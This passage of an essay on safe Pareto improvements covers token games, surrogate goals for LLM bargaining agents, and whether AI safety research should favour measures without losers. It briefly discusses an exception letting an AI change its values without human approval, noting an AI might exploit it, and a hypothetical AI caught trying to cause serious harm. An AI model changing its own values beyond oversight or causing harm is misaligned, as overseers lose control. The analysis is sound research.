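Player 2 therefore has no reason of its own to sign. Player 1 can't buy its consent with a fixed fee either, because after paying the fee player 1 would have less than 6 in the second row. The agreement also prevents few crashes, since players who both dare still crash 88 per cent of the time. If the players could destroy money as well as transfer it, player 1 could dare, player 2 could swerve, and they could then destroy 12 and 10 to reach the same payoffs without a crash.

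Both players can gain when they would never reach the best outcomes on their own. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can send its navy or make an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, each gets −10. Other outcomes are worth 7 in total, but reaching them requires a country to choose a dominated action. By committing to a lottery over those outcomes, the countries can turn each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. The country that backs down then gets 2 instead of 0, and each country gets 3.2 if both make announcements. The formula gives −4 to each if both send navies, but the paper's table lists −5.5.

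### When an SPI exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out when token games produce an SPI if players have one of three extra abilities. The conditions below concern reachable results, which are those that remain after we remove dominated actions. A result is efficient if no other result or lottery is better for one player and no worse for the others.

The first ability is burning utility, for instance by destroying money. This can help because sometimes one player's payoff has to rise while the other's stays low. In one of the paper's games, a result worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 has to become one worth 5 and 0. The players can reach 5 and 5, and player 2 then destroys its 5. For two players who can burn utility, an SPI exists if no reachable result is efficient. It also exists if there is exactly one efficient pair of reachable payoffs, provided that the pair gives one of the players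 its highest reachable payoff and that player could also have ended up with a different payoff. When a plain token game fails and burning utility makes an SPI possible, only one player can gain.

Payments between players make SPIs possible much more often. An SPI exists if every reachable result has a lower total payoff than the highest the players could achieve, because they can then share the difference. If some reachable results do have the highest total, an SPI requires that one player receive the same payoff in all of those results. That payoff must be the player's best or worst reachable one, and the player must have some other reachable payoff. Player 1 meets these conditions in Asymmetric Chicken.

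If we change player 1's 6 to a 5, every outcome except the crash totals 6, and payments between the players no longer help on their own. The players can still bring in an outside bettor. Before playing, they sell the bettor a certificate that pays 24 if both tokens are "dare", and they split the price. They agree that, whatever the tokens, they will choose actions that total 6 and then pay each other whatever is needed to match the original payoffs. If both tokens are "dare", they also pay the 24, which leaves them with −9 each and avoids the crash.

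A bettor who thinks each player will dare one time in six values the certificate at two-thirds. Each player gains a third whatever happens. If the bettor pays the full expected value and has the odds right, the players' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest in the game. The method works in almost any game. It fails only when all reachable results have the same total and no other result has a higher one. This assumes that bettors think every reachable result is possible and will pay something for any certificate with a positive expected value.

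However, the sale must not affect how anyone plays. A bettor who could influence the players would want them both to dare, and players who could commit to daring before the sale could push up the price. All the schemes with payments also assume that players can transfer any amount without loss, but the loser of a real war may have nothing left to pay with.

### How often random games have one

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn between 0 and 1. In each game, they looked for the SPI with the largest total gain, treating all reachable results as equally likely. They compared token games with two alternatives, a single fixed agreement and new instructions to representatives, as in the desert example. The last column below averages the gain over all games, counting it as zero where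 no SPI exists.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New instructions | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burnt utility | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
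| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments produce an SPI about five times as often as plain token games, but in 71 per cent of those cases only one player can gain, as in Asymmetric Chicken. If we count only the games where both players can gain, token games with payments succeed only slightly more often than new instructions with payments. When a token game with payments produces an SPI, the players' total rises by about 0.33 on average, compared with an average total of 1 for a randomly chosen cell.

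The results also depend on which actions players rule out. The table's figures are for players who rule out an action only if a single other action always beats it. If players also rule out actions that a random mixture of others always beats, token games with payments work in 51.6 per cent of games, and plain token games in 13.5 per cent.

Real disputes may offer fewer opportunities than these games, where outcomes are drawn at random and two of them almost never have exactly the same total. When parties divide something of fixed value, every peaceful outcome may have the same total, and payments alone then don't help unless some dominated outcome has a higher total. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which method applies most widely than about how many conflicts any of the methods could prevent.

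### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

Two other kinds of SPI could be useful for AI systems that negotiate on people's behalf. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he cares about. For example, he can make the agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts.

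Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by switching. Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000, his agent refuses 70 per cent of threats, and Alice carries out every threat the agent refuses. Bob's expected loss from the adverts falls from $700 to nothing, while Alice still spends $100 whenever the agent refuses.

So far Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. Threatening to burn $99 might then work as well as threatening to spend $100 on adverts, and both sides would gain. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, or she will keep threatening Bob with adverts.

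Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a method with three separate prompts worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.

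Direct training matched the model's responses to the two kinds of threat slightly better than the three-prompt method did, but it had more side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire, the trained models' choices shifted by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-prompt method. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tested only Bob's side of the problem, not whether a real Alice would believe him.

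More complicated threats may have no obvious substitute. For example, if Bob could answer the adverts with a campaign of his own, it is unclear what the agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money.

In simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a lottery awards a disputed territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, side A would win 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. Both sides can expect to gain from the lottery, but a side that would have won the war could still lose the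 draw.

### Why a party might refuse

Making conflict less destructive can encourage people to demand more. In the last example, suppose B offers A half of the territory, worth 50. A would accept if the alternative were war, which is worth 40 to A, but not if it were the lottery, which is worth 60. B then gets 40 from the lottery instead of the 50 it would have kept without it. An SPI leaves both sides better off only if they bargain as they would have without it, and B has good reason to doubt that A will.

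One remedy is participation independence, which means that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. A would then have to accept the offer of 50. DiGiovanni also discusses a related condition, that a party make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. A party could meet the first condition and fail the second. It might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most of them to use SPIs, when it would otherwise have demanded only 50. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

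Even parties that want an SPI may disagree about which one to use. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, when both players could gain from a token game with payments, they had different favourites 63 per cent of the time. If they adopted one player's favourite, the other got on average only 9 per cent of the most it could have gained. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, each got about 62 per cent. The parties may therefore still dispute who should give way when they choose an SPI, though they have less to lose than in the original dispute.

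DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem for parties that act through computer programs. Each program can read the other's code and renegotiate if their original plans would lead to an inefficient result. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, nobody meets and both people get 0.

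They prove that, under certain conditions, each side loses nothing by using a program that will renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff that side could get in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, so the assistants can fall back on the third slot. Neither side gains by being stubborn, because it could have had 1 anyway by giving in completely. In Asymmetric Chicken, the same guarantee would give each player at least 1 instead of the crash's −9, which is much better than the token game achieves. But the players may fail to agree on anything better than that.

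This larger gain depends on stronger conditions. The sides must choose their programs independently, and each program must be able to read the other's code exactly. Each side must also be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or bargain harder because it has agreed to accept the minimum. If renegotiating makes no difference to a side's expected payoff, that side must still prefer being willing to renegotiate.

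DiGiovanni acknowledges that the conditions about beliefs may not hold. An opponent might look only at whether the other side uses SPIs, and demand more if it does. One of the published algorithms also offers the minimum even to opponents that bargain more aggressively, which may encourage aggressive bargaining. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behaviour might fix this, but nobody has yet confirmed that it works.

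Early commitments can rule out an SPI. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a developer who waits too long could lose the option. A reasonable safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. That exception would need careful testing, because an AI might use it to change its values for other reasons.

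DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without help, so the main reason to work on them now is the risk that someone will rule them out first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind the agenda, plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule SPIs out. It also plans to study when parties would choose SPIs and to measure which parts of the research AI can take over. According to DiGiovanni, current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

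### Who counts as "everyone"

An SPI protects only the players. Suppose the two players in Asymmetric Chicken are AI companies, and daring means releasing a new system early. Suppose also that the public bears a risk equivalent to a loss of 3 whenever company 1 releases early and company 2 holds back, but no such risk when both hold back. Under the token game, company 1 releases early in 60 per cent of the cases where both would otherwise have held back. On average in those cases, company 1 gains 0.6, company 2 loses nothing, and the public loses 1.8.

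Outsiders can also lose when companies avoid a conflict. A price war hurts the companies but helps their customers, who would gain nothing from a simulated one. The outside bettor isn't protected either, and in the earlier example could lose the price of the certificate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't see this as a problem, since the bettor has no other stake in the game and chooses whether to take the bet.

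Whoever designs the new game can also consider the preferences of people who aren't playing it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) defines a safe improvement relative to any set of preferences, which need not be the players' own. If we included the public's preferences in the example of the two AI companies, the token game would not be a safe improvement. Company 1 could not compensate the public, because its gain of 0.6 would not cover the public's loss of 1.8.

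## Deciding whether to limit research to measures without losers

An agreement between two AI companies can benefit both of them and still harm the public more than it helps the companies. Someone setting a research agenda could refuse to study such agreements, or study them and be careful about what to recommend. The table gives three possible rules, starting with the strictest.

| Rule | What researchers may study | What they may recommend |
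|---|---|---|
| Pareto-only | Measures they expect to leave nobody worse off | The same measures |
| Pareto-first | Anything, but measures without losers get priority | Anything, with the same priority |
| Compensation | Anything | A measure with losers only if someone compensates them |

Compared with an unfiltered release, the biology filter was bound to leave biologists worse off, so the Pareto-only rule would have kept researchers from studying it. Under the Pareto-first rule, they could have studied it after giving other defences against engineered epidemics a fair chance. Under the compensation rule, they could have started at once, but they could have recommended the filter only with some remedy for biologists, such as vetted access to the full model.

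A funder who adopts the Pareto-first rule also has to decide how much larger a project's net gain must be to justify leaving some people worse off. Suppose one project would prevent $10 million of harm and leave nobody worse off. Another would prevent $18 million but cost a few people $3 million, for a net gain of $15 million. A funder who uses the rule only to break ties would choose the second project. A funder who accepts losers only when the net gain is at least twice as large would choose the first.

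### The case for a restriction

Agreement is easier when nobody expects to lose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies and countries can work together with little or no competitive disadvantage. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. More than 100 people contributed to the document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Agreement among these competitors is notable, although it is easier to agree on what to research than on rules.

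Measures without losers also avoid some disputes about values. Casper and Mindermann call human disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", though they think voting and similar procedures can produce decisions that people accept. A Pareto improvement requires less agreement, because someone who cares about the total benefit and someone who cares most about the worst off can both support it over the baseline. They may still disagree about which improvement to choose, for instance if one gives two people $9 and $1 and another gives them $4 each.

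DiGiovanni gives a further reason to favour safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which change how parties bargain. Other ways of preventing conflict can backfire, because an AI that demands less is easier to exploit and one that demands more is more likely to end up in conflict. The main kinds of SPI leave each party's demands unchanged, provided the parties don't raise them in anticipation of the SPI.

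Not every Pareto improvement has this advantage. Suppose two countries are bargaining over $100 billion, and each would get $10 billion if the talks failed. If they split the other $80 billion equally, each ends up with $50 billion. A new technology then increases what both would get if the talks failed, to $30 billion for country A and $12 billion for country B. If the talks succeed and they split the remaining $58 billion equally, A now gets $59 billion, but B gets only $41 billion.

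Finally, a measure without losers does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that precautions against future AI rest on limited evidence and may prove disproportionate or unnecessary. They point out that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. However, doing too little is also a mistake, and the Pareto-only rule makes that mistake more likely if the only effective measures have losers.

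### Drexler's argument from abundance

Restricting research to measures without losers would achieve little if hardly any existed. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) gives a reason for optimism. He argues that AI could multiply what humanity produces, perhaps a thousandfold, and that people who expected this would see little point in fighting over their shares. He calls futures that nearly everyone would prefer "Paretotopian".

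In Drexler's example, two parties share one unit of resources. We can assume that each starts with half. The total then grows, and either they split it equally or one of them takes 90 per cent. Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. The figures in brackets show how many doublings each party gains or loses.

| Total after growth | Each party, if they split equally | Party that takes 90% | Party left with 10% |
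|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.75 (+0.58) | 1.35 (+1.43) | 0.15 (−1.74) |
| 1,000 units | 500 (+9.97) | 900 (+10.81) | 100 (+7.64) |

If a party's share of total wealth falls from half to a tenth, it ends up with less than a third of its original wealth after 50 per cent growth, but 200 times its original wealth after thousandfold growth.

On this logarithmic scale, taking 90 per cent instead of half is worth 0.85 of a doubling in both rows, so the temptation to take more doesn't shrink. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, accepts this but argues that people judge gains from their present position. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would usually be much keener to reach $200,000 than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, although the scale treats the two steps as equal.

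The argument becomes stronger if we include Drexler's other assumption, that greed risks conflict. Suppose a party tries to take 90 per cent and, if it fails, is left with what it had before any growth. With 50 per cent growth, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 59 per cent. With thousandfold growth, that chance must be below 8 per cent, because the party would be risking almost ten doublings to gain less than one more.

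These limits depend on diminishing returns, since a party that valued every unit equally would accept a 44 per cent risk of failure even after thousandfold growth. Some people may also care about having more than others. Drexler suggests that growth could leave the order of wealth unchanged, with billionaires building starships and the global poor owning orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to stay on top, but not those who want to rise or have power over others. The later article acknowledges that the desire for power remains a problem.

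People also have to expect the growth soon enough for it to affect their decisions. At 3.5 per cent a year, the economy would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. The later article therefore assumes that decision-makers face something close to a single choice about a very large expansion. It notes that a long series of small choices would be different.

Even if Drexler is right, a safety measure can have losers when everyone gets richer. He compares the future with today, but a company will compare its future under a treaty with its future without one. If it expects 900 units without the treaty and 500 with it, the treaty leaves it 400 units worse off, even though it would still be a thousand times richer than it is now. Drexler's argument is a good reason to study agreements about sharing the gains from AI, but it is much less informative about whether a filter or a pause would have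 losers before those gains arrive.

### Whether any measure benefits everyone

A measure that affects billions of people will probably harm someone, even if it is very safe. If each of 8 billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending up worse off, the expected number of losers is eight, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 3,000. Researchers could ignore very small risks, or judge the measure by people's prospects. Drexler does something similar when he looks for futures that are better for "more or less everyone". Researchers would then have to specify how small a risk, or how few losers, they will ignore.

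Moral disagreement creates a harder problem. In an online discussion of an AI that could make only Pareto improvements, one participant imagined a zealot who thinks that any very powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. The zealot would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, and a heretic would rather have no such AI than be punished by one. One of them will therefore object whether or not the AI punishes heretics, so two people out of billions are enough to rule out every very powerful AI.

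Another participant replied that the zealot might accept a trade. Suppose an AI can hand out 20 cakes to the zealot and nine heretics, and each cake that a heretic receives bothers the zealot as much as a cake of his own pleases him. If everyone gets two, he is much worse off than if nobody gets any. If each heretic gets one and he gets 11, he comes out ahead by two and each heretic by one. This is a Pareto improvement, but the zealot gets more than half of the cakes because he resents what the others receive. Offering such a trade also doesn't help if the zealot refuses every trade.

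We could instead ignore some of what people want for others. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) observes that, when training AI with human preferences, counting preferences about other people's actions can restrict those people's freedom. If we leave out the zealot's wish to punish, he no longer counts as a loser. But we have then decided that his values matter less than the heretic's, the kind of decision a rule against creating losers was supposed to avoid.

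The same problem arises with ordinary safeguards. A filter that stops a terrorist from designing a pathogen leaves the terrorist worse off by his own standards. If his loss counts, the Pareto-only rule forbids research on every effective safeguard against deliberate misuse. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a sensible version of the rule has to specify whose losses count and why.

### What the baseline protects

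A rule against creating losers favours whatever is already in place. In the first section's example, if the unfiltered model came first, adding a filter would cost the biologist $3, so the rule forbids it. If the filtered model came first, removing the filter would cost her neighbour $5, so the rule forbids that too. A developer who expects such a rule therefore has a reason to release a product before anyone can restrict it.

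Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. If a safety measure delays the technology's spread to them, they won't count as losers if we compare their situation with today's, because they have no access to lose, but they might if we compare it with what would have happened without the measure.

Setting the baseline at an earlier date, as the Multilateral Fund does with its cut-off dates, would remove the incentive to rush. We could also compare a measure with a fairer situation than the present one, but people would have to agree on what is fair. A practical argument for using the present as the baseline is that people who do well now can often block a change. Drexler wants policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. These groups' power to block a change is a good reason to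 look for such policies, but it doesn't show that each group is entitled to what it has.

Another objection is that the Pareto-only rule protects even those who put others at risk. It treats a developer that has to pay for a filter as a loser, so researchers could study the filter only if they expected someone else to cover the cost. But if the developer had no right to impose the risk, it has no claim to be paid for reducing it. Paying the developer might also encourage other companies to create risks.

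The best reply to this objection is that the people who create a risk are often not the ones who bear the burden of reducing it. The biology filter reduces its developer's sales somewhat, but much of the burden falls on biologists, most of whom endanger nobody. The objection therefore weakens the developer's claim but not the biologists'. Paying people to stop, as the Multilateral Fund does, can also be cheaper than forcing them.

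### What researchers would miss

A measure that leaves some people worse off may be the only one that works in an emergency, and it may take years to develop. Suppose a company catches one of its AI systems trying to cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues discuss replacing such a system with a weaker but more trusted one, which would leave everyone who depends on the original worse off. Simply stopping the system isn't always safe, because if an AI is steering a car towards a wall, something else has to take over. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which the replacement system takes control. A company that had never studied the replacement because its customers would lose from it couldn't run those drills.

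Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favour "anytime" safety measures, which developers could deploy quickly if necessary. They leave some risks for later because researchers will find it easier to design a defence once they know how the dangerous ability works. Waiting is reasonable if warning of the risk comes early enough. If a measure takes two years to develop and the warning is likely to come only one year ahead, researchers need to start before the warning.

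Drexler's account of how policies change can support either side. He expects AI eventually to give governments a "hard shove from reality" that discredits their existing plans, and he wants researchers to have better policies ready by then. If governments adopt whatever is ready, research on measures without losers makes them more likely to choose one. But if those measures aren't strong enough, governments may improvise. For example, when the United States government restricted Claude Fable 5, a tested way to check users' nationality might have let the Americans who lost access keep it.

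Researchers may also find ways to reduce a measure's cost before anyone bears it, or soon afterwards, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology filter. Unlearning, for example, removes an ability from a model after training. Shah and colleagues note that removing every ability someone could misuse might make the model useless to legitimate researchers. One alternative they describe is to leave the ability in place and check a user's permission only when they try to use it, so that more people could have the full model. Applying the Pareto-only rule at the start might have ended the work before anyone thought of this alternative.

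A defender of the rule could allow a short exploratory study of any measure and stop the work only if nobody can find a version without losers. This answers much of the objection, since it leaves time to discover who would lose and to try a different design. But it doesn't help with measures that will always have losers and that people might still need in an emergency.

### Whether research is harmless until someone adopts the measure

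Researchers often want their work to be adopted, and the things they do to encourage adoption could also make a harsh measure more likely. Shah and colleagues focus on methods that developers can easily add to their current systems. DiGiovanni plans a "pitch" to persuade technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs possible. Drexler hopes that draft agreements will be ready when governments need them. So even if research hurts nobody until a company or government acts on it, as someone who opposes any restriction might say, it could still make that action more likely.

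Research can also create groups that want a measure. Casper and Mindermann expect independent testing companies to turn safety research into standard tests and certificates. These companies would have a financial reason to support mandatory testing, and would organise more easily than the many small developers who might have to pay for it. Some findings can also serve a purpose their authors didn't intend. Casper and Mindermann warn that methods for supervising very capable AI could help companies build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

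But much research is never used. Casper and Mindermann think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They describe the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse images as comparatively mature, and see the lack of adoption and common standards as a main obstacle. None of these authors measures how much a study raises the chance that someone will adopt a measure, so a funder has to estimate this roughly.

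Whether to fund research on a measure that has losers can depend on how likely the measure is to be used unnecessarily. Suppose a study costs $1 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance of an emergency in which the measure would prevent $100 million of harm while costing a few people $20 million. Having the measure ready is worth an average of $4 million, or $3 million after paying for the study. But a company might also adopt the measure when there is no emergency, which would cost the same people $20 million for no benefit. If the study raises the chance of this by 10 percentage points, the study's expected value falls to $1 million, and if it raises the chance by 15 points, the value falls to zero.

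The risk that a measure will be adopted is a reason to be selective, but it doesn't justify the Pareto-only rule, which would exclude the study even if the measure would almost certainly go unused outside an emergency. The Pareto-first rule is a better guide. It keeps the advantages of measures that are easy to agree on, while still allowing work on emergencies and on ways to reduce the losses that other measures impose.

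The compensation rule is a sensible default for recommendations, but it needs exceptions. Without them, an adviser could not recommend a filter unless someone compensated the developer who created the risk. They also could not recommend a long pause, even to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the people who would die while waiting. An adviser who makes exceptions needs another way to compare the losses with the benefits.

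### How published agendas treat costs

Four research agendas show how much people in the field have considered these questions. None adopts any of the three rules as a general policy. The table shows the main costs each agenda mentions and who would bear them.

| Agenda | Costs of safety work | Who would bear them |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026 (DiGiovanni) | Unintended effects of changing how AI systems bargain; expensive changes to training | The bargaining parties and AI companies |
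| Singapore Consensus, 2026 (Casper and Mindermann) | Lost competitive advantage; lost uses of AI; obstacles to useful testing | Developers, countries, users and outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 (Shah and colleagues) | Slower or less capable systems; false alarms; loss of privacy | Developers, users and legitimate researchers |
| Sociotechnical agenda, 2024 (Curtis and colleagues) | A possible short-term fall in model performance | Not stated |

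DiGiovanni's agenda comes closest to the Pareto-only rule, because its subject is safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), measures that benefit every party to a bargain. He plans to ask companies to preserve the option of using SPIs when this is cheap, without pushing for expensive changes to how they train AI. He worries that attempts to protect SPIs could have large and harmful side effects, so he concentrates on narrow, clear mistakes by AI models. His plans for testing models and for conceptual research don't mention people outside the bargain.

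Casper and Mindermann highlight areas of mutual interest but don't limit their agenda to them. They define these areas by the risks to the developers and countries that cooperate, so a measure can qualify even if some users lose. One of their examples is a shared filter that removes instructions for biological weapons and similar material from companies' training data. They say no developer benefits from having such material. That may be true, but an imprecise filter could also remove ordinary biology, making the model less useful to a vaccine researcher who relies on it.

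They say that safe design will "always require some trade-offs with genuinely useful capabilities", and that better knowledge of which abilities are harmful can reduce those trade-offs. They also say that monitoring users can hinder people who test a system for weaknesses. In their chapters on assessing, building and controlling AI, they don't discuss compensation for anyone who loses, and they leave policy research out of the document.

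Shah and colleagues want researchers to measure how much each safety feature reduces performance and to "expand the Pareto frontier", which means finding designs that improve safety or usefulness without reducing the other. Sometimes a design improves both. For instance, models that write out their reasoning tend to perform better and are easier for people to check.

Here, "Pareto" refers to the properties of a system, not to the people affected by it. Suppose a new filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 90, and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless ones instead of 4. The new filter is better on both measures, but if it blocks 60 per cent of virologists' harmless requests and the old one blocked 20, the virologists are worse off. An engineer could therefore expand the Pareto frontier without making a Pareto improvement for the people affected.

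Shah and colleagues recognise that safeguards can obstruct legitimate researchers and flag harmless questions. In their sections on monitoring and access, they look for ways to reduce these burdens, such as identity checks and gradual releases, but do not discuss compensating people for the burdens that remain.

Curtis and colleagues wanted safety research to pay more attention to society. They proposed requiring companies to consult a wide range of people, including women, ethnic minorities, elderly and disabled people, and people in poorer countries, before releasing a powerful AI system. They reasoned that members of a group often know best how a technology will affect it, and may notice harm first. The same reasoning would support consulting virologists before switching on a biology filter. But none of the agenda's 15 proposals addresses who would lose out from a safety measure. The closest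 is a proposal for research on liability, which would help governments hold companies responsible for "the risks they impose on society".

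## Ranking measures that leave some people worse off

If a research agenda allows measures that leave some people worse off, it needs a way to compare those measures, and the main criteria from economics and philosophy often rank them differently. We can see where by applying all the criteria to one invented example. Let welfare mean how well a person's life is going, on a scale that lets us compare people. A society has 80 members of the public and 10 specialists, each with a welfare of 100, and 10 badly off people, each with a welfare of 25.

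The government can adopt one of three safety measures. A security upgrade at AI companies helps everyone slightly. A filter prevents more harm than the upgrade but obstructs specialists' work. An identity check also prevents more harm than the upgrade, but people who are badly off and lack documents lose access to a service they rely on.

| Measure | Public (80) | Specialists (10) | Badly off (10) |
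|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security upgrade | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Filter | +4 | −12 | +4 |
| 3. Identity check | +4 | +4 | −10 |

Only the security upgrade is a Pareto improvement. Each measure comes first on at least one of these criteria:

| Criterion | Upgrade | Filter | Identity check | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in total welfare | 100 | 240 | 260 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Gain in the sum of square roots (prioritarianism) | 5.5 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 2, 3, 1 |
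| Welfare of the worst-off person | 26 | 29 | 15 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Largest individual loss | 0 | 12 | 10 | 1, 3, 2 |

Compensation can remove much of the disagreement between the criteria. Suppose people can transfer welfare as easily as money. If each member of the public gives up 1.5 of their gain, the 120 raised is enough to give each specialist 12. Each member of the public still gains 2.5, the badly off gain 4, and the specialists return to 100, so the filter is now a Pareto improvement. Its square-root score rises to 13.8, and it ties with the upgrade for the smallest loss. Only total welfare still favours the identity check. A funder who is unsure which criterion is right therefore has good reason to look first for a way to compensate those who lose.

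However, if the badly off had to contribute as much to the compensation as the public, the filter's square-root score would fall to 13.2, slightly below its score without compensation. This is because the badly off would be helping to pay people four times as well off as themselves.

### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest criterion adds up everyone's change in welfare and favours the measure with the largest total. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does the same with money, and economists usually justify it by the Kaldor-Hicks test, since a positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers. The identity check also ranks above the filter on this test, because switching to it from the filter gives each specialist 16 and leaves each badly off person 14 worse off, so the specialists could fully compensate the losers and still have 20 left between them.

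The test appeals to economists because it seems to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks likened that comparison to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who combines the readings has to weight them, and equal weights are only one choice.

A common complaint is that the winners usually don't compensate the losers. In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino cites the economist Amartya Sen, who asked why a change is an improvement just because the winners could compensate the losers. In our example, an uncompensated specialist ends up at 88 whether or not the public could have compensated them.

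DeMartino thinks the best reply is to consider many decisions together. People who lose from one measure may gain from others, so a society that always follows the test might make everyone better off in the long run. Suppose the government adopts 20 measures like the filter, and ten people chosen at random lose each time. Each person can expect to gain 48 in total, and only about one in 90 ends up worse off than at the start. But if the same ten specialists lose every time, each loses 240, more than twice the welfare they began with.

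The reply therefore works only if losses are fairly small and fall on different people each time. AI safeguards may not meet the second condition, because a biologist can run into a biology filter on one new model after another. DeMartino also objects that the reply depends on money being able to repair every harm, including the loss of a community or self-respect.

Another problem is the Scitovsky reversal, in which a change passes the test and then undoing it passes too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man and a woman would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

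| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| After the project | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

The project passes the test because the woman could give the man one unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two of wheat, and she would have what she started with. But cancelling the project also passes, because the man could then give the woman one unit of wheat. She would have one unit of each good, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he did under the project.

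According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and reversing it fails. Coleman's project doesn't meet this condition. The entry also describes a related fault that Boadway found in 1974. If we add up the most that winners would pay and subtract what losers would need as compensation, the total can be positive for both a change and its reversal, even when neither passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

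Just and colleagues argue that reversals rarely matter in practice. They disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. Without compensation, if the economy's productive capacity stays the same, they can occur only if there is an inferior good, one that people want less of as they get richer. If that capacity changes, they can occur only if the economy becomes able to produce more of some things but less of others.

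A filter may do that, since it provides more protection against misuse and less help with biology. Just and colleagues reply that most policies come in many versions, and that the contradiction disappears when we consider the whole range. Developers can make a filter stricter or looser, so anyone assessing one should compare several settings, not only on and off.

### Weighting money by income

Cost-benefit analysis values things by what people would pay for them, which favours people who have money. A rough draft by Lozada (2021), *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework*, gives an extreme example. If we ignore the effect on incentives, a theft passes the Kaldor-Hicks test when the thief is rich enough to have paid the owner's price, but not when the thief is poor.

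Distributional weights are meant to correct this bias. They count a pound as worth more when it goes to a poorer person. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), gives this formula for a group's weight:

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

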